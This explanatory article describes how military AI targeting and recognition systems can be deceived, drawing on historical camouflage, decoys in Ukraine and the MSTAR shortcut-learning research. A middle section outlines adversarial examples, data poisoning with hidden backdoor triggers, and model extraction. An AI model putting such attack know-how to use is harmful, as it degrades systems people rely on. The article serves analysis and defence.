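# Counter-AI and Battlefield Deception: How Military AI Can Be Fooled

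## How military AI perceives targets and how it can be deceived

Counter-AI is action meant to make an opponent's AI-enabled military system fail, mislead its users or lose their trust. Armed forces now use machine learning to find vehicles in drone video, steer weapons and sort intelligence. Machine learning software extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Enemies try to fool it with methods far older than computers and with others that exist only because of how machine learning works.

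Both sides in the war in Ukraine field drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and guide themselves to them, according to McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. Terminal guidance is the simplest case. A pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to it, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself, even if jamming has cut the radio link. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study from early 2025, put the success rate of drone strikes at around 10 to 20 percent without self-guidance and 70 to 80 percent with it. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because the study drew on interviews with officials and with drone makers, who have a commercial interest in the technology. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, quoted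 in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called this kind of guidance "task-level autonomy", in which software handles the tracking, the locking on and the final approach but does not run the whole mission.

Other software analyses video so that people don't have to watch it. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, has a module that does this with drone footage as it arrives. The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026) quotes Danylo Tsvok, head of the defence ministry's AI centre, as saying the module detects roughly 70 percent of enemy hardware in about 2.2 seconds.

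Decision-support systems, used further from the front, analyse data and suggest targets or courses of action to a commander. The American system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up targeting. Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users had doubled since January and that, according to the Pentagon, the system helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the campaign against Iran. In *The Data Is the Target*, Probasco and Bresnick (2026) list Russia, China and Israel among the other states adopting such systems.

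### From sensor to decision

When a reconnaissance drone flies over a tank parked at the edge of a wood, its camera records reflected light. A thermal camera would record heat, and a radar would record echoes. An object's appearance to a given sensor is called its signature, so one tank has several. The software works only on the grid of numbers that the sensor produced. If those numbers are misleading, no later stage of processing can check them against the tank itself.

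A detector then searches the image for regions that match patterns it learned earlier. This is automatic target recognition, software that finds and labels military objects in sensor data. According to CSIS, such software on Ukrainian drones worked in combat at an average distance of about 1 km, up from 300 metres, and at up to 2 km in good conditions. For each region, the detector returns a label, such as "tank", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the pixels fit the learned pattern. On familiar images, a score of 0.9 may mean the label is right roughly nine times in ten, but this is not guaranteed. In *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, Lohn (2020) doctored a photograph of a university building so that a standard classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence.

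Next comes the threshold. The software discards every detection that scores below a set value and passes on the rest.

A tracker links detections from one video frame to the next, which filters out detections that appear only briefly. Suppose a detector recognizes a tank in 80 percent of frames and mistakes a certain shadow for a tank in 10 percent. If the software requires at least three detections in five frames, the tank passes about 94 percent of the time and the shadow less than 1 percent. These figures assume that errors in each frame are independent, which is roughly true of noise. The assumption fails for a decoy, which is a false object or emission built to pass for a real target, because a good decoy looks like a tank in all five frames.

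Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one judgement. A camera's identification of a tank carries more weight if a thermal image shows a warm engine in the same place. Lohn describes the same arrangement in a self-driving car, where one model processes video, another processes radar or laser data, and a third weighs the two results. Fooling the camera alone may achieve nothing, so an attacker may need to fool both sensors or find a point that everything else depends on.

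At the end of the chain, either a person reviews the result or the machine acts on it. CSIS found in early 2025 that Ukrainian forces left the decision to engage to humans. That may no longer be true of every weapon in the war. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets with no operator. Such weapons do not yet dominate the battlefield, as McAuliffe notes, but some exist, and an error that gets past their threshold, tracker and fusion step results in a strike.

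Human review also depends on how much time reviewers have. The Maven figures come to about 340 targets a day. Many people shared that work, so the number does not show how long anyone spent on each target, but it gives an idea of how quickly a reviewer would have to notice something odd.

### Training data

The detector learns everything it can match from training data, a collection of examples usually labelled by people. During training, a program runs the model on an example, compares the output with the correct label, and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the error. It repeats this over the whole collection many times. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, gives the example of a system that learns to identify enemy armoured vehicles. People must first decide whether it should identify all enemy armour or one type from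 one adversary. Their decision determines which images the developers collect, and so what the finished model can find.

Training favours any pattern that separates the labels, whether or not it has anything to do with tanks. If most of the tank photographs came from open fields and most of the tractor photographs from farmyards, the model will classify the vehicles partly by their background. Accuracy usually falls when the data in use differ from the training data because of a new season, a new sensor or a new type of vehicle. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

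An enemy can create such a difference on purpose. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* notes that an attacker can invent infinite variations, while the training set is finite. A detector trained on varied weather, angles and distances can handle a good deal of novelty, so the report's warning that a model may fail utterly on data even slightly unlike its training set is too strong as a general rule. But the detector's developers can't list in advance which novelties it will handle. According to CSIS, Ukrainian firms train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can retrain them quickly. This makes the models narrower but lets engineers correct failures sooner.

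### Two errors and one threshold

A detector can miss a real target (a false negative) or report a non-target as a target (a false positive). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. For example, a drone might survey a district containing 20 tanks and 80 objects that look somewhat like tanks, such as tractors, wrecks and sheds. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this general pattern.

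| Threshold | Tanks reported | Tanks missed (false negatives) | Other objects reported (false positives) | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 40 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 2 | 16 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 80% |

As long as some tractors score higher than some tanks, no threshold can eliminate both missed tanks and false alarms. Only a better detector can do that. The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. A reconnaissance unit with analysts to spare may accept 40 false alarms to find one more tank, but a weapon that fires by itself should not be set that way. A detection rate also means little without the number of false alarms. Delta's 70 percent could come with few of them or a great many.

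Deception can hide real targets, which causes false negatives, or present fake ones, which causes false positives. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector found 18 tanks and missed two. If netting lowers the scores of six of those 18 below the threshold, the detector misses eight. Getting a tank labelled as a tractor also counts as hiding it. Without netting, ten decoys that each score 0.7 would raise the number of false reports from 16 to 26, leaving only 41 percent of all reports correct.

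The two aims also reinforce each other. Suppose the drone's operators, tired of chasing decoys, raise the threshold to 0.8. All ten decoys disappear from the screen, but so do six real tanks that nobody had camouflaged. False alarms can also make operators lose trust in the system. The Belfer Center lists three things an attacker may want: to cause damage, to hide something, or to degrade faith in the system. Its example of lost faith is a security alarm that goes off so often that the guards switch it off.

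A decoy may be useful even if the enemy soon recognizes it. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, argues that deception should now aim at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as at the enemy commander, and that even a rejected decoy uses up analysts' attention or computing capacity. Maurin served in a command post at Pokrovsk in Ukraine and has since founded a company that makes decoys. He says that the effect on automated classifiers is a proposal, and that at the front he saw people react to a fake radio call. He also acknowledges that a system trained on confirmed examples of a fake will label it as one.

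### Points of attack

Shaza Arif, writing in the Australian defence journal The Forge, lists three targets for an attacker: sensors, communication links, and the places where armed forces store and label data. The Atlantic Council adds a fourth, the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training), which an attacker could steal. An attacker can also target the object in front of the sensor and the person viewing the screen, which makes six in all.

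| Point of attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Object | Changes its signature, or builds a false one |
| Signal | Drowns or imitates what a sensor or receiver picks up |
| Training data | Corrupts the examples before the model learns from them |
| Live data feed | Plants false reports, or alters or cuts data on the way to the software |
| Model | Steals, copies or alters it |
| Human user | Exploits the haste, habits or distrust of whoever reads the output |

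Computer scientists sort attacks differently, by when they happen and what they change. The standard reference is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the American standards institute NIST. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model but leaves the model unchanged. The typical tool is an adversarial example, an input altered by calculation so that the model gets it wrong. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern that has this effect when placed in a scene. Lohn points out that evasion need not be subtle. In a broad sense, hanging a camouflage net is also evasion, though it requires no mathematics or knowledge of any model.

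Poisoning attacks happen during training and produce a model that misbehaves. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later show it to the finished model. Until the trigger is shown, the model can pass ordinary tests.

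In model extraction, an attacker recovers the model, or a close copy, from captured hardware or by recording its outputs for many queries. The extraction itself causes no errors, but the attacker can later use the copy to design an evasion attack and test it in private.

The options for attacking a model depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about it. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it. Vassilev and colleagues treat white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test and regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since an attacker can often send queries through the same interface as any customer. Armies don't give their enemies this access, so a battlefield attacker without a captured copy has to design the attack on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the real one. This hope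 has some basis, because Ukrainian engineers often build on open-source vision models, according to CSIS, so an opponent may know the general design and lack only the final parameters. NIST calls such in-between cases grey-box attacks.

The terms for attacks on signals come from electronic warfare. Jamming drowns a signal in noise, while spoofing replaces it with a believable false one. If an enemy jams a drone's satellite navigation, the drone can't get a position from it and may fall back on its camera. If the enemy spoofs the signal instead, the drone calculates a wrong position and may keep navigating by it.

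### Cyberattack and physical destruction

An ordinary cyberattack exploits a flaw in code, a stolen password or a careless user, and engineers can usually patch the flaw once they find it. Counter-AI in the narrow sense needs no such flaw, because the enemy shapes the inputs or training data of a program that runs exactly as written. The Cipher Brief stresses that such an attack can succeed without changing a line of code, which makes it nearly invisible to conventional security monitoring. Lohn argues that the weakness is also harder to patch because it lies in what the model learned. Vassilev and colleagues therefore leave attacks on the surrounding computers to existing cybersecurity taxonomies.

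In practice, cyberattacks and attacks on AI models overlap. An intruder who breaks into a contractor's server to alter training images is using a cyberattack to carry out a poisoning attack, so the contractor needs defences against both.

Destruction is easier to distinguish from deception, because the owner of a drone knows when it has been shot down, while a deceived drone keeps flying and reporting. Some sources group the two together as attacks on AI. The Atlantic Council lists both physical damage to hardware and poisoned data as ways to attack an AI system. Defense One (2025) reports that Chinese military writing divides the targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and includes strikes on data centres.

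## Camouflage and decoys from 1917 to the war in Ukraine

Concealment makes an object's signature harder to separate from its background, while a decoy adds a false signature. Armies used both long before there were electronic sensors to fool. Finabel (2025), an organisation for cooperation between European armies, points to the Quaker guns of the American Civil War, which were wooden imitations of cannon. The evidence that deception works is thinner than the number of such stories suggests, because the victims rarely know how often they were fooled and the deceiver usually sees only part of the result. Soldiers still often cite this history as proof.

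### Dazzle paint on ships

In 1917 German submarines were sinking British merchant ships in great numbers, and no paint could hide a ship in every light and weather. The artist Norman Wilkinson proposed painting ships in bold, clashing patterns, which became known as dazzle, that would mislead a submariner about a ship's course. At about 35 knots, a German torpedo took almost a minute to cover a kilometre, so the submariner had to estimate the ship's course and speed and aim at the point where ship and torpedo would meet. If he misjudged the course, he aimed at the wrong point.

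The British and American navies painted thousands of ships but never ran a controlled comparison in battle. In British figures from 1918, submarines attacked dazzle-painted ships on 1.47 percent of voyages and plain ships on 1.12 percent, but 43 percent of the painted ships hit by a torpedo sank, against 54 percent of the plain ones. The painted ships were larger on average, which could explain both differences. *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on* (Meese and Strong, 2025) reports that the British concluded after the war that they had no clear evidence that dazzle had ever confused the enemy. The Americans celebrated that only 1 percent of their painted ships had sunk, without working out the rate for unpainted ones.

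Leo Blodgett, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the first measurements in 1919. His observers looked at painted model ships through a periscope and set a dial to the course they thought each ship was on. He reported errors of up to about 60 degrees. Meese and Strong reanalysed his data and found that the paint accounted for only about 7 degrees. A larger error, of 19 to 23 degrees, came from people's tendency, regardless of paint, to see ships as sailing more nearly parallel to the horizon than they were.

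Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, found the same two effects with 16 volunteers, who judged the course of a computer model of the liner *Mauretania* in plain grey and in five patterns. A pattern the researchers designed to twist the apparent course, with circles that shrank towards the bow, did so by about 10 degrees. The real ship's wartime pattern produced only 1 degree more twist than grey paint. The researchers used these errors in simulated torpedo attacks. On some courses the twist added to the horizon error and on others it cancelled it, so overall the patterns protected ships little or no better than grey. A strong twist did help long, fast ships at a distance when the observer had only a weak horizon error, as experienced sailors tended to. Tim Meese worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent, but they reached similar results from data gathered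 a century apart.

### Deceptions that fit what the enemy expects

In the dazzle experiments, observers made their biggest error even without dazzle paint, and the paint protected a ship only where it increased that error. Deception planners in the Second World War similarly reinforced mistaken beliefs that the enemy already held.

In 1944 the Allies could not hide the army gathering in England, so they misled the Germans about where it would land. Operation Fortitude included an invented formation, the First US Army Group, in south-east England, opposite the Pas-de-Calais. *To Survive, Deceive* (Hémez, 2021) opens with the operation's best-known image, a photograph of four men carrying what appears to be a 30-ton Sherman tank. False radio traffic and misleading intelligence probably mattered more than the inflatable tanks, since few German aircraft got over England to photograph them. As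 Toroi (2024) explains in *The Persistent Effectiveness of Decoys in Land Forces’ Operations*, the Germans saw the Pas-de-Calais as the most logical landing site, and the invented army group appeared in German documents.

A deception needs less evidence when the enemy already leans towards believing it. In probability theory, the odds of a hypothesis after new evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a German analyst thought Calais twice as likely as Normandy to be the landing site, and thought a tank camp in Kent three times as likely if the Allies planned to land at Calais as if they planned to land in Normandy. Seeing the camp would raise the odds in favour of Calais from 2:1 to 6:1. An analyst who started at 4:1 in favour of Normandy would still favour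 it after seeing the camp, but only by 4:3.

Operation Bertram, before the battle of El Alamein in October 1942, was meant to mislead the Germans about when as well as where the British would attack. The British planned to attack in the north. They set out dummy lorries there weeks in advance, let German reconnaissance get used to them, and then moved tanks in at night under lorry-shaped covers, so that nothing seemed to have changed. In the south they built a dummy water pipeline at a pace that suggested an attack in November. When the attack came on 23 October, one of the two German armoured divisions was behind the southern part of the front. It might have been there anyway, because the Germans were short of fuel and had to guard the whole line.

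The same approach worked eighty years later. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes how Ukraine publicized its coming Kherson offensive in 2022 so insistently that Russia moved troops there from the Kharkiv region. Ukraine then attacked at Kharkiv too. Because the Kherson offensive was real, it provided better cover than an invented one would have.

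Toroi distinguishes deception that makes an enemy more certain of a wrong answer from deception that only makes him less certain of everything. Radar chaff, strips of metal foil dropped from aircraft, is the second kind. British bombers first used it over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The strips were about half as long as the German radar's wavelength, so they returned strong echoes for their size. Clouds of them filled the screens with false echoes, and operators could no longer pick out the bombers. The British lost 12 of 791 aircraft, well below their usual rate. The Germans adapted, and by early 1944 many of their night fighters carried a radar with a longer wavelength, on which the existing strips had little effect.

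### Kosovo, 1999

NATO's air war against Yugoslavia was an unusually good test of camouflage and decoys against a modern air force, because investigators could inspect the ground afterwards. For 78 days, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslav forces, including tanks and guns dispersed across Kosovo. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) gives four rival counts of the damage.

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
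|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO assessment, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Pentagon presented its figures at a briefing on the day the bombing ended. *Disjointed War*, a study of the campaign by the research organisation RAND, notes that the slides did not specify whether the vehicles had been destroyed, damaged or only attacked. At the briefing, Defense Secretary William Cohen spoke of "destroying" artillery and armour.

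For the September assessment, 200 people spent nine weeks checking 1,955 pilot reports. They accepted a strike as successful only if at least one other source, such as cockpit video, satellite images or wreckage, supported the pilot's report. Nearly half the reports failed this test. A strike could count as successful without destroying its target. A British defence minister told Parliament that the 93 tanks and self-propelled guns had been "destroyed or damaged", and that NATO had found 26 of them as wrecks, 14 tanks and 12 guns (Hansard, 2000).

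Newsweek's 14 tanks are those same 14 wrecks. The magazine had obtained a draft by a team that visited the strike sites in July 1999. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000), the team's job was to study how well the munitions had worked on whatever equipment remained, not to count successful strikes. Most of the gap between Newsweek's and NATO's figures therefore comes from counting different things. Newsweek and the British minister did give different figures for wrecked personnel carriers, 18 and 12 respectively.

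That leaves 67 tanks and guns that NATO counted as hit but did not find. *True Blue*, whose author had been a consultant to the Air Force on the campaign, argues that the Yugoslavs used about a hundred heavy transporters to take them away for repair during the withdrawal. *Disjointed War* doubts this. The ground team found no drag marks, Yugoslav forces had few heavy vehicle movers by RAND's account, and the units that left Kosovo seemed in good order. Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms control agreement can't be a simple record of losses. They show its tank holdings falling by nine over the year, from 1,025 to 1,016, which is fewer than the number of tank wrecks NATO found, and a tank that was damaged and then repaired would not count as a loss. NATO most likely destroyed a few dozen armoured vehicles and damaged an unknown number of others, and many of the remaining strikes probably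 missed or hit something else.

The number of strikes that hit decoys is harder to establish. NATO identified 25 decoys among its 1,102 validated strikes, or about 2 percent. Newsweek, quoted in The Irish Times' *Report claims NATO lost war in Kosovo*, wrote that the bombs "blew up hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys", but this gives no separate number for decoys. NATO's figure is probably too low, because NATO could only count decoys that at least one of its sources had exposed. Requiring a second source protects against errors in a pilot's memory, but cockpit video shows the same plywood tank that fooled the pilot.

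Even so, *Disjointed War* gives most of the credit to concealment and circumstances. Cloud covered at least half the sky 72 percent of the time. Yugoslav units spread out under trees and in villages and often moved before aircraft could respond to a sighting. Pilots generally stayed at medium altitude to avoid ground fire and had to identify each target positively before attacking.

General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, argued that the bombing had succeeded by forcing this equipment into hiding, where it was useless. Hiding normally limits what an army can do, since a tank under a tree can't hold a road. It limited the Yugoslavs little in Kosovo because they faced no serious opponent on the ground. Their forces there more than tripled during the bombing and kept expelling Kosovar Albanians.

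### Ground decoys in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine now use decoys in large numbers. The simplest were shop mannequins with imitation weapons, which Ukrainian troops set up near Kharkiv in 2022. The Ukrainian company Metinvest builds replicas of guns and radars from cheap materials, including sewer pipe. Toroi reports that a copy of an American M777 howitzer takes about two weeks to make, while a copy of a Soviet-designed D-20 gun takes four days.

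Inflatable vehicles are quicker to move. The designer Viktor Talanov, interviewed in Forces News' *From bouncy castles to the battlefield*, makes launchers and tanks that soldiers can inflate within minutes, with a heat source inside to fool thermal cameras. He says a decoy is useful even when a drone operator recognises it, because the operator then has to doubt the next real vehicle. Talanov has a commercial interest in this claim, but Toroi describes a Russian tactic that relied on the same effect. Russian troops put out inflatables where the Ukrainians would find them, waited a few days, then replaced them with real weapons for an ambush.

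Metal reflectors can fool radar. A reflector with the right shape sends a radar wave back towards its source, so a small object can produce the echo of a large one. Russian forces placed reflectors next to a bridge to create a second, false bridge on the radar of incoming missiles. They also hung simple metal reflectors from balloons to imitate missiles or drones.

A decoy also has to fit its surroundings. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys* notes that an inflatable launcher leaves no track marks, and recommends placing it where a real one has recently stood. In an article for the Modern War Institute, American air defence officers Trevor Alexander and Christopher Burlison describe the decoys used by Ukrainian units with Patriot missiles, the American system that Ukraine relies on against Russian ballistic missiles. The decoys are made of painted wood, metal and parts from broken equipment. A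 team stays nearby and moves the false radar and launchers around, so that a drone crew watching for several days sees something like a working battery. After a strike, people tend the wreckage, which encourages the Russians to believe that they have hit the real thing.

These decoys do not have to be perfect. Jamming and air defences keep the better reconnaissance drones away, so Russian analysts often work from poor video taken at high altitude. They may later notice that an interceptor is made of wood, but by then the real battery has had time to fire or move.

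Outsiders can't easily measure how well decoys work. Alexander and Burlison point out that Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys* makes the same argument about HIMARS, an American rocket launcher. By mid-2022 Russia claimed to have destroyed 44, when only 16 had arrived. Decoys may well have contributed to these inflated counts, but armies exaggerate their successes for many other reasons, such as propaganda and double counting. In 1999 the Yugoslav army claimed 47 NATO aircraft when NATO had lost two. Videos of missiles hitting decoys are better evidence, though they show only the successes. Toroi mentions one in which a Russian Iskander missile costing about 3 million euros strikes an inflatable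 HIMARS.

Alexander and Burlison also recommend decoys for American air defence units in the Middle East, since Russia has shared targeting intelligence with Iran. Their recommendation draws on Ukraine and the 2026 war with Iran, but it does not describe what American units did there.

### What decoys do to a search

Decoys can weaken even a fairly good detector. In a hypothetical case, an army has 20 real launchers and 80 decoys, and the enemy's software classifies 90 percent of the real launchers and 50 percent of the decoys as launchers. It therefore reports 18 real launchers and 40 decoys, so only 18 of its 58 alarms, or 31 percent, are correct. The odds rule from Fortitude gives the same result. The initial odds that an object is real are 1 to 4. An alarm multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, which raises them only to 1.8 to 4, or 18 to 40.

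| Decoys | Share of decoys accepted | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 18 | 100% |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 28 | 64% |
| 80 | 50% | 40 | 58 | 31% |
| 80 | 10% | 8 | 26 | 69% |

Without decoys, an enemy with 18 missiles that never miss destroys 18 launchers. With 80 decoys, the enemy has to choose among 58 alarms, of which 31 percent are correct, and destroys between five and six launchers on average. Better software helps the enemy a great deal. If it mistook only 10 percent of the decoys for launchers, the defender would need 400 decoys to bring the share of correct alarms back down to 31 percent.

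Toroi and *The Strategic Role Of Decoys* both quote Chinese figures for such effects. One decoy for every real target is supposed to reduce losses by 40 percent, and three are supposed to reduce them by 50 percent and make the enemy use 70 percent more ammunition. Toroi attributes the figures to a Chinese study, but the footnotes of *The Strategic Role Of Decoys* lead to a 2012 article in the newspaper China Youth Daily. The loss figures are at least plausible. If the enemy had a limited number of missiles and could not tell decoys from real targets, one decoy per target would cut losses by 50 percent and three would cut them by 75 percent. The Chinese figures are lower, as they should be if the enemy recognises some of the decoys. But planners should not rely on them without knowing how anyone arrived at them.

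### Unarmed drones and the cost of shooting them down

Russia has applied the same reasoning in the air. According to the Associated Press' November 2024 investigation, *Operation False Target*, Russia devised a plan in late 2022 to send armed drones towards Ukrainian cities among dozens of unarmed ones, some stuffed with rags or foam. Maurin names two of the decoys, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball that focuses an incoming radar wave onto a reflector, which sends it back to its source. This makes a small, cheap aircraft look about as large on radar as an armed Shahed. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, told the Associated Press that each drone is "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude.

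Estimates of the share of decoys vary. In November 2024 the Associated Press reported that decoys made up more than half of the drones flying at Ukraine, when Russia was launching close to 2,000 a month. The factory was then building about 40 unarmed drones and 10 armed ones a day, so the share would be 80 percent if Russia launched the two types in the same proportion. Maurin, writing in October 2026, cites media reports of 50 percent and links to a report by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform that puts the share at about 40 percent.

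According to Maurin, a decoy costs under $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy spends 50 times what the attacker did, or 400 times if the missile costs $4 million, the highest price Toroi mentions. Decoys also make the raid itself cheaper. An armed drone cost an estimated $50,000 in late 2024, so a day's output of 40 decoys and 10 armed drones cost at most about $900,000. Producing the same 50 radar targets with armed drones alone would have cost $2.5 million.

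The comparison is quite different when the defender has a cheaper weapon. Maurin puts the price of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500, a quarter of the upper price for a decoy. If half of the incoming drones are armed and every Sting hits, Ukraine spends $5,000 for each armed drone it brings down. If only one in three hits, it spends $15,000, still far less than the price of the armed drone. Ukraine also brings down many drones with jamming or other weapons, so the cost ratio for expensive missiles applies to only part of the raid.

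A defender can be right to fire a missile that costs more than the drone it hits. Suppose that half the drones are armed and that an armed drone which gets through does $2 million of damage on average. Letting an unidentified drone pass then costs $1 million on average, so a $500,000 missile is worth firing even though it will hit a decoy half the time. Decoys do their lasting harm by using up the defender's stock of missiles. The Associated Press reports that faster and more powerful missiles often follow the drones once air defences are exhausted. One type of decoy also carries a camera that shows Russia where Ukrainian air defences are before the decoy is shot down.

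These decoys work even when the defenders know about them. Ukrainian crews know that many of the points on their screens are harmless, but they can't tell which.

### Human observers and automated classifiers

Maurin proposes judging deception by whether the enemy spends more on engaging the decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action. In his own example, the deception cost almost nothing. On 5 January 2025, in the command post at Pokrovsk, he had to find out whether Russian troops had taken a trench that Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy the next day. He knew the Russians were listening, so he pretended over the radio to be in the trench and asked for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person, apparently a prisoner, and starting to check the trench. The Ukrainians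 now knew who held the position. Maurin's unit later used the same method to pretend to hold ground while it evacuated survivors elsewhere.

The bunker example shows only that people came out in response to a voice, so Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

The same distinction between fooling people and fooling a classifier applies to the other cases. German intelligence officers believed the First US Army Group was real, and NATO pilots in Kosovo chose their targets by eye and with sensors that people interpreted. In Alexander and Burlison's description of a strike on a false Patriot battery, a team of analysts identifies the target. The Russian drones with radar lenses do affect a machine, but a radar that displays a point without identifying it is not a classifier. In November 2026, *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*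 (Miller, 2026) reported on Russian mannequins in trenches with the comment that AI systems "could" mistake them for soldiers, which is a guess about the software.

Lovell and colleagues describe a 2016 study in which Bekers and colleagues tested dazzle, an old form of ship camouflage, on software. They put dazzle patterns on computer models of ships and ran a recognition algorithm trained only on unpainted ships. In bright weather, the algorithm's accuracy on two test ships fell from 72 to 56 percent. In poor weather, the difference disappeared. Because the algorithm had not been trained on dazzle, this simulation shows what a new pattern can do at first, but not whether it would still work against software that has since trained on it.

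Classifiers are probably easier to fool than people in some ways and harder in others. A detector that examines single images won't account for the daily routine around a Patriot decoy, or for a launcher's lack of tracks, unless its developers included such clues. A crude model with the right outline might therefore pass. But software can compare thermal and visible images of every object without tiring, and developers can retrain it on the decoys they expose. Maurin therefore expects a new false signature to work best when the enemy first encounters it, as chaff did over Hamburg.

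Toroi suggests judging decoys by how quickly the enemy destroys them. That measures whether the decoys fooled the enemy's targeting process as a whole, but a missile strike on an inflatable launcher does not show whether an analyst or a program selected it.

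## Target recognition on unfamiliar battlefields

A detector that recognises a tank on a summer training ground may miss it under snow or a camouflage net. Both are cases of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Anyone can cause such a shift without knowing the model, whereas an attacker needs the model or a stand-in to calculate an adversarial example. Every army has camouflage nets, though their effect on a detector is harder to predict than that of an adversarial example.

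War constantly produces these differences. Smoke hides parts of a vehicle, and battle damage changes its outline. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, lists what crews in Ukraine have added to their vehicles: first logs on the sides of trucks, then cages, nets, spikes and the shells that turn a tank into a "turtle tank". The crews wanted protection from explosives, but the shell also hides the tank's turret. Equipment introduced after developers have collected their images is missing from the training data.

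The sensor changes too. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, mentions dirt on a sensor, updates to its software, and slow changes in the landscape that reduce a model's accuracy without any obvious failure. It also warns that a model trained without data from freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold.

### Shortcuts and overconfidence

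Some models recognise targets in new scenes much better than others, depending on which clues they learned to use in training. A model that recognises tanks by the open fields behind them is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a clue that works in the training data but fails elsewhere. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut because developers usually take the test images from the same collection as the training images, where the shortcut still works.

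Unlike a person, many classifiers can't report that a vehicle is unfamiliar, because they only compare the labels they were trained on. The National Academies wrote that such models "do not know what they do not know". The classifier calculates a raw score for each label, raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total, which gives confidence scores that add up to 1. Suppose a familiar tank gets raw scores of 10 for "tank", 6 for "truck" and 5 for "tractor", which makes the confidence in "tank" 98 percent. An unfamiliar object that matches nothing well might get 2, −2 and −3. The confidence in "tank" is again 98 percent, because only the differences between the scores affect the result.

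Some detectors score each label separately, so an unfamiliar vehicle can get a low score on all of them. If every score is below the detection threshold, the system does not alert the operator to the vehicle.

### MSTAR and the ground around the vehicle

The best-documented case of a shortcut in military target recognition involves radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed image by combining echoes gathered as the sensor moves, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested SAR recognition software on MSTAR, a public image collection from the 1990s that shows nine Soviet-designed military vehicles and a bulldozer.

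Neural networks now score about 99 percent on the standard test for recognizing targets in radar images, but the test images closely resemble the training images. The training images were taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees, and both show vehicles on similar flat grassland. According to *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023), the vehicles' serial numbers and configurations also match.

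Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained a modern network on the frames. The network identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A second network, which saw the vehicle and only a little ground, scored 98.5 percent. The vehicle is therefore enough for a high score, but a network can also identify most of the vehicles from the surrounding ground alone.

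Because Shaya trained these networks separately, the result shows that the ground contains a usable clue, but not how much a network trained on whole images relies on it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) measured that reliance in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, then removed and restored these regions in every combination. A region's contribution is how much restoring it raises the score for the correct label on average, a measure from game theory called the Shapley value. In eight networks, the ground accounted for 27 to 50 percent of the total contribution.

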